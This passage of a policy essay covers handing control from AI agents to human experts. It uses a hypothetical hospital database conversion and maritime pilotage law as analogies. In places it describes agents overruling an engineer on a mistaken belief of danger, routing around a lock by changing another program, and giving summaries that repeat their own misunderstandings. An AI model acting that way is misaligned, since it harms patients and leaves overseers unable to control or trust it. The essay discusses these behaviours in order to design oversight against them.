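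Their first, negative result is that unless the agent keeps asking for help at a steady rate, in some situations it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many regions that the agent never asks about most of them. The agent learns nothing about one region from an answer about another, so it has to guess in most of them.

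The solution relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible difference must shrink as the situations become more alike. The mentor's behaviour must also be simple enough to learn from examples. The agent then uses an ordinary learning method to choose an action, but asks for help if the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. Over time, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help approach zero.

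This can take a very long time. The proof's upper limit on the number of questions depends on how many features describe a situation. With ten features and a million steps, the limit is about 720,000 questions, ignoring constants and smaller terms. An agent might need far fewer in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must earn high rewards as well as avoid disaster. Unlike Kosoy, they allow infinitely many states, so the agent can't ask about each one. They also defend local generalisation with a medical example. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, they argue, a good description of the spots would place them far apart.

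This defence would fail in the hospital. The agent's description of the children's ward omits the cabinets, so the agent would judge the ward familiar and carry on. Measures of novelty are likely to fail wherever the danger depends on a fact that only local people know, and this is the strongest reason to set part of the handoff zone in advance.

### How reliable the expert has to be

These methods make very different demands on the expert.

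| Work | What the expert may get wrong | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | Decisions may be biased or inconsistent | The expert behaves in use as in the training data |
| Mozannar and Sontag | Any rate of error | A record of the expert's past decisions |
| Kosoy | Most choices may be second-best | The expert never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally |
| Cohen and Hutter | Performance may be poor | For safety, the mentor would not cause the catastrophe |
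| Ebtekar and Cohen | Mentors may not recognise every danger | For safety, they always know a safe action |
| Plaut and colleagues | Choices may be second-best | For real safety, the mentor is almost always safe |

Learning-to-defer methods measure pH and give a bad expert fewer cases. The work on mentors mostly treats pH as zero, or close to it, for the disasters that matter, but real experts are not that safe. If the hospital's engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of an accident per conversion, the chance of at least one accident in 250 conversions is 22 percent, and an agent proved to be nearly as safe as the engineer would have about the same risk. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

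The mentor-based agents also call on their mentors less and less. Under compulsory pilotage, however, a ship needs a pilot on its hundredth visit just as it did on its first, unless the authority decides that its officers have earned an exemption.

### When one error leads to another

So far pA has been a fixed number for each task. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* treats it as something that changes from minute to minute, because an agent that has just made a mistake may build on it. The paper separates state incidents, in which the agent has a false picture of the project, from action incidents, in which it attempts something it can't or mustn't do. It then uses a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists also apply to aftershocks:

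λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(eₜ) + Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ φᵢⱼ(t − s, eₜ) dNⱼ(s)

Here λᵢ(t), the rate of type i incidents at time t, is the background rate μᵢ plus the fading effects of every earlier incident. The background rate applies even if nothing has gone wrong before. Nⱼ counts the past incidents of type j, and φᵢⱼ is the amount by which one of them, at an earlier time s, still raises the rate of type i. The term eₜ is the effort somebody puts into checking the agent's work, and the model assumes that more checking never raises the rates.

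The authors tested whether a record of past incidents helps to predict new ones. Their first dataset, AgentLogs, contains traces of coding agents working on GitHub projects. They fitted the model separately to each of five projects and tested it on 78 held-out sessions containing 52 incidents. The second dataset, ODCV-Bench, has agents carry out tasks in which goals and constraints conflict. It supplied 9,017 decisions, including 270 failures. Its records have no timestamps for individual steps, so the authors instead predicted whether each decision would fail.

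| Prediction | Gain from using incident history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, when incidents happen | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs, when they happen and of which type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench, whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A nat is a unit of predictive accuracy on a logarithmic scale, and a gain of one nat means that a model gave about 2.7 times as much probability to what happened. The gain in timing averages about 0.2 nats per incident over the 52 incidents in AgentLogs, which is useful but modest. The authors call the analysis exploratory, and their intervals leave out uncertainty about which events count as errors. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because some sessions may be harder than others in ways that the comparison model didn't account for.

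If errors cluster, the basic rule can give different results on the same night. Suppose pA is normally 0.16 percent and doubles after a mistake. The value of handing over then rises from $1,000 to $17,000 and falls again as the effect fades.

The paper then describes a policy trained to decide when to switch between human and AI control, how much to check, and when to let the AI resume. All of these results come from a simulation. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6 on the paper's combined measure of benefits and costs, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When a human started in control, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the human in charge throughout.

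The simulated policy responds to risk and cost much as the basic rule would suggest. In runs that began under AI control, it put the human in control 0.9 percent of the time when errors were half as contagious as in the standard case, 46.4 percent in the standard case, and 73.6 percent when they were one and a half times as contagious. When the human's fixed cost rose from three-quarters of the standard figure to one and a quarter times it, the human's share fell from 76 percent to 13.7 percent. Higher switching fees made whoever started in control more likely to stay there. But the simulation assumes that human checking stops errors from spreading, so it can't show how well real supervisors would stop them.

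Incident history could be a good reason to require more handoffs than a fixed rule does, but it couldn't replace the rule, because an agent might work all night without error and then make its first mistake in the children's ward.

### An expert who may not step in

The basic rule also assumes that every worthwhile handoff happens. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) drop that assumption in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*. In their model, either a person or a machine controls a robot at any moment. While the machine is in control, the person may override it, but a tired or trusting person often won't. They call the probability of an override p.

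If a person's override succeeds with probability p, relying on it reduces the expected future loss by p × D, where D is the extra loss from leaving the machine in control. Taking over also imposes a loss h on the person, so relying on the override is worthwhile only if D is greater than h/p. In the test case, h is 0.3, so D must be above about 0.43 for an attentive person (p = 0.7) and above 1 for an inattentive one (p = 0.3).

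The machine can also prompt the person to take over, which makes the transfer certain but adds a loss, a. Banik and Hovakimyan show that an unprompted override can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a). This threshold is 0.6 when a is 0.2, the value they use. Below it, they advise prompting the person or making it easier to take over.

One part of the paper's main theorem looks mistaken. Given the paper's own losses, a requested handoff reduces the expected loss only if D is greater than h + a, which is 0.5 here. But when p is 0.3, the theorem implies that a handoff is worth requesting as soon as D exceeds 0.29.

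The paper tests the full switching policy on a simulated drone descending to a set height over three seconds, with a second automatic controller standing in for the human. The policy's total cost was 40.5, which was 6 percent lower than with the human stand-in in control throughout and 11 percent lower than with the machine. (The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35 and 47 percent, which don't match its table of results.) A policy that called in the human whenever the drone was too far from its target had the highest cost, 55.3. It did worse than never switching because it ignored both the cost of switching and whether the human would respond.

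The hospital's lock would bring p close to 1, because the engineer doesn't have to be watching at the right moment. This would lower the threshold for a worthwhile takeover from h/p almost to h. In the drone example, with an inattentive human, the threshold would fall from 1 to about 0.3.

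## How control passes from the agent to the expert

The hospital's lock ensures that an engineer takes charge before the dispensing database changes. The engineer still has to work out what the agent has done and what it was about to do. In the worked example, the risk added by the transfer cost $5,000 on average. A briefing costs much less. If an extra half hour of briefing takes $100 of the engineer's time, it pays for itself by lowering the chance of a $10 million accident by one in 100,000.

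### What master and pilot tell each other

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency for shipping. Under the IMO's *Recommendations on training and certification and on operational procedures for maritime pilots* (2004), the procedure starts well before the pilot boards. The ship sends its expected arrival time as early as possible and keeps updating it so that the pilot station can plan. The first message also gives the ship's length, draught, speed and destination. The pilot then boards far enough out to leave time and sea room for a briefing.

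On the bridge, the master gives the pilot a pilot card, a standard sheet describing the ship, and explains how quickly the ship turns at different speeds and how far it travels before stopping. The master must also mention any unusual handling, any trouble with the engines or navigation equipment, and any limitations of the crew. The two then discuss the weather, depth, currents and traffic, and the tugs and moorings at the berth. They agree on a plan, including what to do if something goes wrong, and on the language everyone will speak.

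The International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA, 2021) recommends that pilots bring their own card, with facts about the waterway and a list of what they need from the crew. The card should make clear that the crew may use the autopilot only with the pilot's express consent, and that a qualified helmsman must be ready to take over the steering at once.

Neither card replaces the conversation. IMPA warns that the figures on a ship's card describe a new vessel in the open sea, so they may be wrong for a ship with a fouled hull or damaged propeller in the pilot's waters. Pilots don't have to sign the card, because a signature might seem to confirm that it is accurate. An operator's figures for its agent can have a similar weakness. The maintenance company may have tested its agent on a tidy copy of a database, with identical cabinets on every ward and no nurses using them.

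Ships and berths vary so much that a pilot approaches each combination differently. In *Remote Pilotage*, a study based on interviews with accident investigators and automation experts, Bouyssou Chen (2026) says this variation is why the exchange matters so much, and notes that aircraft are far more standardised. Hospitals are probably more like ships than aircraft in this respect.

If the master is absent or won't cooperate, the pilot must judge whether the job is still safe. If it is, IMPA advises the pilot to adjust how they work and report the master. If it isn't, the pilot should refuse to proceed, advise the crew on anchoring or otherwise make the ship safe, and notify the authorities. The hospital's engineer needs the same option when an agent can't explain its work coherently.

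When one pilot relieves another partway through a passage, they may have little time to talk. IMPA tells them to pass on the most critical facts first, especially any unusual handling. Where practical, the outgoing pilot also repeats what the master said earlier and asks the master to confirm it, so that errors don't creep in as information passes from person to person. If the hospital's engineers change shift during a conversion, the outgoing engineer could likewise repeat the briefing to the incoming engineer while the agent checks each statement against its log.

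### How briefings go wrong

A crew often has very little time between the pilot's arrival on the bridge and the start of the approach, according to the *Report on P&I claims involving vessels under pilotage 1999-2019* by the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members are mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities. Officers who have never visited the port may struggle to take in the whole passage plan. The insurers suggest that ports publish their usual plans online so that crews can study them beforehand and the briefing can focus on what is different that day.

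The insurers also reproduce a 2016 survey by the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association. It drew 879 valid responses, mostly from masters, covering 472 ports. The exchange generally worked well, and 84 percent were satisfied with the pilot's conduct. But some briefings were only spoken, while others included checklists and written passage plans from both sides. Some pilots boarded well inside pilotage waters, far from the charted boarding point. Masters in several countries worried about pilots' English, and some doubted that pilots knew the latest electronically controlled engines. Pilots who spoke to tug crews in the local language had to translate for the bridge while directing the ship.

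Those answers come mainly from the people whom pilots relieve, who had little reason to report their own failings. Preston's human-factors project at York, which is still under way, draws on documents and conversations with pilots. It has found some of the same difficulties, including the location of the boarding area, language barriers, and bridge equipment that differs in type and layout from ship to ship. These problems are credible because both pilots and the people they relieve raise them, but neither source measures how much each one matters.

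People can also become complacent about ships that call regularly, IMPA warns. It advises pilots to shorten the exchange for these ships but never to drop it. The shorter version should focus on what may have changed since the last visit.

All of this could go wrong at the hospital too. The agent might call the engineer only after installing the new software and shutting down the old, which is like picking up a pilot halfway up the channel. It might identify cabinets by network address when the engineer knows them by ward. If the hospital uses agents from four suppliers, each may present its work on a different screen. By the thirtieth routine update, the engineer may open the session without reading anything.

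Some of these problems are easier to fix in software. The agent usually knows in the afternoon that an update will reach the database that night, so it can book the engineer and send a summary before anyone is tired or rushed. The health authority could require every supplier to use the same format. Shipping doesn't have a common format yet. The Chamber's survey suggested an international standard for the exchange, with the pilot's plan shown visually.

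### The sequence on an autonomous ship

In the master-pilot exchange, a person decides what to mention, but an automated system has to detect for itself that something has gone wrong and then keep the ship safe until a person is ready. IMO adopted rules for this in May 2026 in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code applies to cargo ships and has been available for voluntary use since 1 July 2026. A binding version should come into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026).

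The code separates the limits of a single system from the limits of the ship. An operational design domain is the range of conditions in which one system, such as a set of cameras, can work as intended. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can and can't do safely.

Suppose a cargo ship with nobody on board, supervised from a centre ashore, meets fog outside a harbour. The sequence might then be:

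1. The cameras can no longer see as far as their design domain requires. The camera system detects this and alerts the operators ashore, if possible before it crosses the limit.
2. At low speed, radar still gives a good enough picture, so the ship as a whole remains within its envelope. IMO calls this a degraded state, and the voyage can continue.
3. The radar fails as well, and the ship leaves its envelope. It enters a fallback state, a safe condition that its designers fixed in advance. Here, it anchors clear of other traffic and notifies the operators.
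4. The operators work out what has happened, assume responsibility and take control. The ship resumes normal operation once it is back within its envelope.
5. If the anchor drags, the fallback has failed and a contingency plan applies, such as calling a tug.

Under the code, operators can override the automatic navigation at any stage, without waiting for the fourth step. The control they use is simple, works immediately and doesn't depend on the system it overrides. IMO also wants designers to be able to test each fallback state, including the way out of it. A ship may need more than one fallback state, since it can't anchor in water that is too deep.

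An override has to work immediately, but the people using it should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation. These requirements can conflict, because someone who takes control in the first second may not know which way the ship is turning. A good fallback state resolves the conflict, since the ship can wait in it while the operator assesses the situation. Without one, the warning has to come early enough for the operator to do this before acting. The code doesn't quantify "ample time", but an owner can. If operators need 15 minutes, a ship travelling at 10 knots will cover 2.5 nautical miles in that time, so the alert must reach them when the ship is at least that far from the hazard.

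When control moves between the ship and the shore, or between two centres ashore, exactly one of them must have it at every moment. Displays on the ship and ashore should show who has control. IMO also requires every such ship to have a human master, on board or ashore, whatever mode it operates in. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs time to become familiar with the ship before taking responsibility.

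The code classes pilots as third parties, along with ports and traffic services, who deal with the ship but don't operate it. The provision on ample time and sufficient information covers only crew and remote operators. For third parties, IMO asks mainly for reliable communication and a way to judge which alerts are urgent. A port state can presumably still require a pilot, since the code gives autonomous ships no privilege over others. But the pilot would have to rely on other rules, or on the remote master's goodwill, to get a proper briefing. A handoff rule for AI agents should itself give the local expert the right to a proper briefing.

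In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz describes a related danger, the "capability gap". Under the code, a person can be responsible for a ship without having the time, information or authority to control it. The hospital would have such a gap if its engineer signed in and took formal charge but could see only the agent's own progress bar.

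IMO plans a trial period before it makes the code binding, and was due to begin work on the framework for that trial in December 2026. Neves da Luz argues that the trials should include transfers between control centres, poor connections and overrides under time pressure, because people may learn more from near misses and failed interventions than from uneventful voyages. The hospital could run such a trial on a duplicate database by interrupting a conversion at a random point, calling the engineer, and measuring how long they take to say correctly which wards have changed and what will happen next. It could use the slower results to decide how much time is ample.

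### Takeovers in cars and mines

In a car with an automated lane-keeping system, the person who has to take over is already in the driver's seat but may not be paying attention to the road. UN Regulation 157 covers these systems, which drive the car while switched on. The driver can override the system at any time. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand, and any built-in screen the driver was using for something else switches off. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must be able to stop the car.

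The rules for cars now extend beyond lane keeping. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The regulations include common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the systems.

Two features of the lane-keeping rules would suit the hospital. The first is blanking a screen, which removes one distraction for an on-call engineer who may be dealing with a broken printer when the agent asks for help. The rules also specify what happens if nobody answers, whereas many software agents just leave a question on the screen.

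Surface mines have adopted similar measures for remotely operated trucks and excavators. One automation expert told Bouyssou Chen that mines had removed nonessential displays to reduce the load on operators, and that a machine can stop automatically if its operator stops responding. A halted truck is usually safe where it is, but a ship stopped in a current or a database left half-converted may not be.

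The car is a poor model for the expertise involved because its driver needs only ordinary driving skill. The main difficulty there is getting the driver's attention back on the road. The hospital's engineer has to know about the microgram cabinets and understand a job that the agent may have been doing for hours, so getting their attention with an alarm isn't enough.

### Why a halt is not a handoff

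OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Speed matters if an agent is doing something nobody should continue, such as attacking another computer, and the person who gives the order doesn't need to understand the job to see that it has to end.

The dispensing database is different because somebody has to finish the work or undo it. If the agent converts 100 records a second, it could change another 3,500 before the halt took effect. It might stop partway through a ward's records, and the halt, like any off switch, would leave nobody in charge.

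Even a system that can halt an agent in one second could have this problem, because a handoff also requires a safe place to stop, someone qualified to continue, and an account of the work that this person can check. The hospital should still have a fast halt for emergencies, but it should design the conversion so that an ordinary stop takes effect only between wards.

### What the agent should hand over

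A useful briefing covers the goal, the actions taken, the current state, which steps can be undone, any doubts, and the time left. For example, the hospital's agent might send the engineer this briefing at 10 p.m., two hours before the midnight drug round.

| Item | What the agent reports | What the engineer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Install new dispensing software, which stores doses in a different format | Confirms that the pharmacy approved the update |
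| Actions taken | Installed the software on a spare server and converted a duplicate database without errors. Changed nothing in the live database | Checks the hospital's own log |
| Current state | The old software is running every cabinet. The last backup finished at 9 p.m. | Looks at the live database and orders a fresh backup |
| Steps that can be undone | A converted ward can go back to the old format until a nurse takes a drug from its cabinet | Keeps the cabinet locked until the ward passes a check |
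| Steps that can't be undone | After that, restoring the backup would erase the record of what the nurse took. Deleting the old software would remove the way back | Leaves the old software in place until after the next drug round |
| Doubts and assumptions | No doubts. Assumes that every cabinet reads milligrams, as the manufacturer's manual states | Knows that the children's ward is different |
| Time left | The company's maintenance slot ends at 5 a.m. The old software could safely run for weeks | Ignores the 5 a.m. deadline if the work needs longer |

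The row on doubts and assumptions could prevent the accident. Asking only about doubts would produce nothing, for the same reason that voluntary escalation would fail here. If the agent must also list the facts it relied on but didn't check, it might include the milligrams, and the engineer would see the mistake immediately. But the agent may not recognise that it has made an assumption, or may bury the important one among 200 trivial ones. A short list, with the assumptions that could harm a patient at the top, would give the engineer a better chance of spotting the mistake.

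The row on time separates commercial deadlines from safety deadlines, because an engineer who sees only "two hours left" at 3 a.m. may hurry just to meet the maintenance company's schedule.

The engineer also shouldn't rely on the agent's account of its work. An agent that misunderstands the project, like the coding agent in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, will repeat that misunderstanding in its summary. The hospital therefore needs a log that the agent can't edit, as well as the separate view of the database.

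The engineer then gives the other half of the briefing, explaining the microgram cabinets and setting the order of work, which starts with one adult ward after the midnight round and ends with the children's ward. The agent may read any record without asking but must get the engineer's consent before each change, much as a ship's crew must get the pilot's consent before using the autopilot. If a cabinet rejects the new format, the agent will restore the old one on that ward.

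Before the session starts, the agent repeats the plan and the engineer corrects any mistakes. The engineer then opens the session, and the log records this as the moment control passed. Both must also know beforehand who may overrule whom during the session. For the same reason, pilots sometimes print their legal role on the card they give the master.

The IMO wants autonomous ships to keep their logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what people and machines did. A hospital might keep its logs longer, because someone may discover a wrong dose only when reviewing a patient's treatment months later.

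### If no engineer answers

Before the session opens, the fallback state is easy to reach because the old software is still running. The agent leaves the database alone and calls the second engineer on the list. If nobody replies, the agent must never treat the silence as permission. It goes back to other work, since the update can wait until the next night.

If the update closes a security hole that attackers are already using, each night of delay adds risk. The agent should note this risk under "time left" when it first books the engineer, so the hospital can arrange cover. If the hospital still can't find anyone, the senior pharmacist's emergency credential would open the database, but the pharmacist may know less than the engineer about converting it. Disconnecting the database from the internet for the night might be safer.

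Losing the engineer during the session is harder to handle. They might have to leave halfway through a ward, perhaps because of a power failure elsewhere. If the agent stopped at once, that ward's cabinet would have some doses in each format. The engineer and the agent should agree beforehand that, after perhaps ten minutes without a reply, the agent will restore the ward it is working on, keep its cabinet locked until the old format is back, and start no other wards. It would then tell the night pharmacist which wards had changed. This lets the agent make one kind of change alone, but only by a procedure that the engineer has chosen and tested on the duplicate.

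If the restoration also failed, the hospital would need a contingency plan, as an autonomous ship does when its anchor drags. Nurses could work from paper charts while the pharmacist issued drugs by hand. This is slow and has its own risks, so the ward staff should practise it before the first conversion.

### Giving control back

Once the next drug round has gone normally, the engineer can hand back control. The agent then needs a briefing too, because the engineer may have changed settings directly or dropped a step. Suppose the adult wards are now in the new format, but the engineer has left the children's ward in the old one until a technician can inspect its cabinets. An agent with the original goal would see that ward as unfinished work. The lock would stop it from converting the records, but it might try to fix the mismatch by changing another program that sends doses to the cabinets.

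To prevent this, the engineer should say what remains undone, why, and who will finish it. The agent should replace its original goal with this instruction, reread the current state instead of relying on its earlier notes, and say what it now intends to do. IMO has incoming masters become familiar with a ship before they take responsibility for it, and an agent resuming work after several hours needs to do the same with the system it is working on.

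Once the engineer is satisfied, they close the session, which automatically ends the agent's permission to change the database. The hospital's sign-in system should confirm that the permission has ended, since a forgotten open session would leave the agent inside the zone with nobody directing it. If the session ended in a fallback state, the agent shouldn't resume, even after the fault has cleared, until somebody has checked the conditions for recovery that the hospital set in advance.

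The engineer should also record the microgram cabinets in the hospital's equipment register, so that the next agent has this information and the next briefing can be shorter. That briefing should still cover whatever has changed since, including any cabinets the hospital has bought or moved.

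## Who decides while the expert has control

After the hospital's engineer opens a session, the agent may still think one of the engineer's orders is wrong. Suppose the engineer is busy and says only to leave the children's ward as it is. The agent's copy of the manufacturer's manual gives one format for every cabinet, and the agent predicts that using two formats will cause dosing errors. Masters and pilots have had disagreements like this for centuries, and courts have developed fairly detailed rules for them.

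### Command and conduct

The pilot's conduct covers the ship's movement. G. K. Geen's *The Law of Pilotage*, which Quick summarises, lists rudder orders, courses, speed, anchoring and whistle signals. The master's command covers the rest. In 1895 the US Supreme Court held that a master with a pilot aboard still had to see to the safety of the ship and the stowage of its cargo, and that the master and crew had to keep a good lookout.

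Quick's distinction between power and authority explains this split. At sea the master has both, but in pilotage waters the authority to direct the ship passes to the pilot. The pilot can't get the engines started without the master's support, and the master breaks the law by sailing without the pilot's agreement. Quick concludes that neither should move the ship without the other. The master answers to the owner and the flag state, and the pilot answers to the local pilotage authority, so a passage goes ahead only if both sides can accept it.

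This mutual veto works best before the ship sails, when a disagreement only causes delay. Once the ship is under way, nobody can debate every rudder order. The British judge Stephen Lushington warned in 1860 that if courts encouraged masters to interfere, there would be "a double authority on board", and accidents would follow. The master and pilot therefore have to agree on whether to sail and on the plan, and after that one person gives the orders. The hospital can do the same by having the agent raise its objections during the briefing, while the old software is still running, and requiring a much better reason for any later objection.

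### The argument that a pilot only advises

Many mariners instead describe the pilot as an adviser. Smirnov, in *Pilot–Master Interaction* (2026), draws on more than 18 years in command of large ships and describes the pilot as a source of local knowledge and "navigational advice". The National Academies also found commentators, including some pilots, who called the pilot an adviser.

This view has a legal basis. Regulation 34-1 in chapter V of SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, forbids owners and others to stop masters from making decisions they consider necessary for safety. On the face of it, the master therefore never loses control of the ship and can't share it, according to *Compulsory pilotage*, a chapter in a book on maritime responsibility. Watchkeeping rules support the same reading. In South Africa, a pilot's presence doesn't relieve the master or the officer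 of the watch of their duties for the ship's safety, under the *Merchant Shipping (Training, Certification and Safe Manning) Regulations, 2021* (acts.co.za). In Belgium, where the pilot is legally an adviser, the master keeps full legal control even when the pilot has effective command in practice, according to Gard's survey. Shipowners also usually pay for a pilot's mistakes, so it is natural to think of the decisions as the master's.

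Quick replies that no American court has ever held compulsory pilotage to be advisory, and suggests that the idea came from courts in continental Europe. Quick also objects on practical grounds that pilots who see themselves as advisers may go along with a passage they think unsafe, believing that the master will bear the final responsibility. The port would then lose the independent judgement that compulsory pilotage is meant to provide.

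The international rules support the adviser view less than they seem to. They establish that the master keeps a duty to protect the ship, which Quick accepts, but not who gives the orders when nothing is wrong. A master can make the final decision in an emergency without having conduct of the ship the rest of the time.

But the confusion is itself dangerous. Smirnov describes bridges where several people notice a growing risk and nobody acts, because each assumes that somebody else is dealing with it. This is one master's opinion, not a study, but it suggests a simple precaution, which is to list the decisions that need a clear owner. Smirnov's list includes speed, the use of tugs and when to abandon the approach. The hospital could write a similar list. The engineer would decide the order of the wards and when each one is finished, the agent would decide how to phrase a database command,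 and either could call a stop between wards.

### Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States and Panama

Canada's *Pilotage Act* (1985), in its 2020 version, defines a pilot as someone who has the conduct of a ship but doesn't belong to it. In a compulsory area, a master without a pilotage certificate may take the conduct only if the pilot is endangering the ship or the authority has waived the requirement. The pilot is "responsible to the master for the safe navigation of the ship", but this doesn't entitle the master to choose the course. A speaker in Canada's parliament, quoted by openparliament.ca (2014), went further, saying the pilot has "sole responsibility" for safe navigation and the master can step in only on grounds of danger.

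The United Kingdom's *Pilotage Act 1987* has almost the same definition. British judges have described the pilot's position in ways that are hard to reconcile. A 1989 ruling held that a pilot is an independent professional and nobody's servant, but a 1993 ruling held that the law makes the pilot the shipowner's servant in everything connected with navigation (Youde, 2014, *Westlaw UK Pilotage Law*). The question in both cases was whether a harbour authority had to pay for a pilot's negligence, so neither ruling gives the owner a right to direct the pilot.

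The United States has two pilotage systems. State laws cover ships in international trade, which make up more than 90 percent of the merchant ships moving in US waters, according to Maritime Magazines. These ships take an independent pilot. Federal law requires ships trading between US ports to be under the "direction and control" of a federally licensed pilot, who can be the ship's own master or mate. The ship then has local knowledge on the bridge but no outsider to check the master's judgement. Congress has restored a second check in some waters. The U.S. Code (2016) requires a pilot from outside the crew in part of Prince William Sound in Alaska. It also directs the government to designate waters where tankers of more than 1,600 gross tons must carry a separate licensed officer on the bridge.

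The Panama Canal gives its pilots the most control. Gard's survey, written before Panama took over the canal at the end of 1999, describes them as taking command of the ship, unlike pilots in most ports. According to the National Academies, the canal accepted more liability in return for more control. The Panama Canal Authority's *Agreement No. 360* (2019) is slightly narrower, giving the pilot control of the ship's "navigation and movement" and leaving the crew to run the ship. The master or a qualified officer must keep the pilot informed and make sure the crew carries out the pilot's orders promptly.

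In the older locks, the pilot also gives orders to the canal's locomotives, which tow the ship on steel cables. A canal pilot therefore has some of the power, in Quick's sense, as well as the authority, although the crew still operate the ship's engines and rudder. Some masters have resisted this control. According to Maritime Professional (2013), the canal's operator complained that year that several were reluctant to let trainee pilots manoeuvre their ships under a qualified pilot's supervision.

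Even the canal uses advisers for small boats. A craft under 20 metres normally carries a "transit advisor", who passes on procedures to its crew, and gets a pilot only in special circumstances, presumably because a yacht can do little harm to a lock. A health authority could similarly distinguish between the dispensing database and, for example, the software that prints ward menus.

### When a master may displace a pilot

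A master who wants to take back the conduct needs a good reason. Quick gives three grounds in American law:

- The pilot is manifestly incompetent.
- The pilot is drunk or otherwise incapacitated.
- The pilot's actions are putting the ship in clear and imminent danger.

A ship's master has both a right and a duty to step in if the ship's safety is at stake. In 1933, a Washington state court held that a master may displace an obviously incompetent or drunken pilot but is required to do so only if the pilot is making an obvious mistake. Under a British ruling of 1857, the duty also covers dangers that the pilot doesn't foresee.

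Canada's test is looser as written. The master needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the pilot's actions are endangering the ship "in any way". But a master who takes over must send the Minister of Transport a written explanation within three days, and mere impatience with the pilot's caution would be hard to justify in that report.

A ship is still subject to compulsory pilotage after its master displaces a pilot. According to Quick, the master must ask for another pilot or resolve the dispute with the first one before continuing. An impatient master therefore gains nothing by finding fault with a careful pilot.

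The National Academies found that masters rarely relieve a pilot, though many question the pilot about the passage. Masters feel legal and operational pressure not to countermand the pilot's orders, and on many foreign ships, poor English, unfamiliar waters or limited ship-handling skill make them even less likely to do so. The rarity of these interventions therefore doesn't prove that pilots are nearly always right. The master of the container ship Cosco Busan didn't effectively challenge the pilot before the ship hit a bridge in San Francisco Bay in 2007.

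Compulsory pilotage would achieve very little if the master could overrule the pilot at will, because the master would be under commercial pressure from the owner. But if the master had no right to intervene, a ship could be wrecked because its pilot collapsed or misread a buoy, even with a competent officer on the bridge.

English law also keeps the roles of master and pilot separate. Youde describes a Humber pilot who left the service to become master of the *Anna Merryl*. In 2002 the master refused to take a pilot on the way out to sea, claiming to be one already. The port prosecuted, and the master pleaded guilty, because a pilot is by definition someone who doesn't belong to the ship. Similarly, a maintenance agent would not become the hospital's local expert by learning about the microgram cabinets, although its operator might apply for an exemption.

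### How far an agent's right to object should go

An agent that thinks an order is wrong could respond in four ways. It could **warn** the expert and carry on, **pause** until the expert confirms the order, **refuse** to carry out the order even after confirmation, or **overrule** the expert by doing something the expert has forbidden or hasn't ordered.

A master may overrule a pilot in an emergency, but an agent shouldn't have that right, because its judgement of danger depends on local facts it lacks. In the disagreement over the children's ward, the manual gives the agent seemingly reasonable grounds to believe the engineer is endangering patients. Under Canada's test, it could take over and convert the ward, causing the accident the handoff was supposed to prevent. A master also needs the right to overrule because a moving ship can't wait, whereas an agent can usually stop. In the few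 cases where stopping is harmful, such as halfway through a ward, the agent can follow the fallback procedure the engineer chose beforehand.

Warnings should always be allowed, since they leave the decision with the engineer. Pausing and refusing need grounds that don't require the agent to know the hospital better than the engineer does. Three such grounds roughly match the grounds for displacing a pilot:

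- **Danger the agent is qualified to recognise.** The engineer orders the agent to delete the old software while six wards still depend on it. This is a fact about the software, which the agent knows as well as a master knows the ship.
- **An obvious mistake.** At 3 a.m. the engineer types the number of the children's ward instead of an adult ward. The order contradicts the engineer's own plan, so the agent can spot the error without knowing anything about cabinets.
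- **Incapacity.** The engineer's orders stop making sense, or arrive from an unfamiliar computer faster than anyone could type. The engineer may be ill, or somebody may have stolen the password.

In each case the agent should pause first, because the engineer may have a good explanation. If the engineer confirms the order and the danger remains, the agent may refuse. It should then call the second engineer, just as a ship's master must ask for another pilot. The hospital should send the health authority a written account within a few days. The agent may never refuse an order because of the maintenance company's deadline.

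Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position on disagreement in general. A model may voice concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It may not resist its overseers by deception, sabotage or evading shutdown. It should preferably object before a task begins, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting. The constitution therefore broadly allows the first three responses and rules out the fourth. But it is one company's policy for its own models, and the health authority would need a rule for agents from every supplier.

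### Three ways to divide the work

How much the agent's objections matter depends on who carries out the work. The hospital could choose whether the engineer does the work, directs the agent, or approves a plan that the agent then carries out.

| Design | Warn | Pause | Refuse | Overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert acts directly | Yes | Only through a short delay that the hospital builds in | Not applicable, as the agent receives no orders | No |
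| The expert directs and the agent executes | Yes | Yes, until the expert confirms | Yes, on the listed grounds | No |
| The expert approves the agent's plan | Yes, in the plan and during the work | Yes, whenever the facts no longer match the plan | Yes, by withdrawing the plan | No, so a rejected plan stays rejected |

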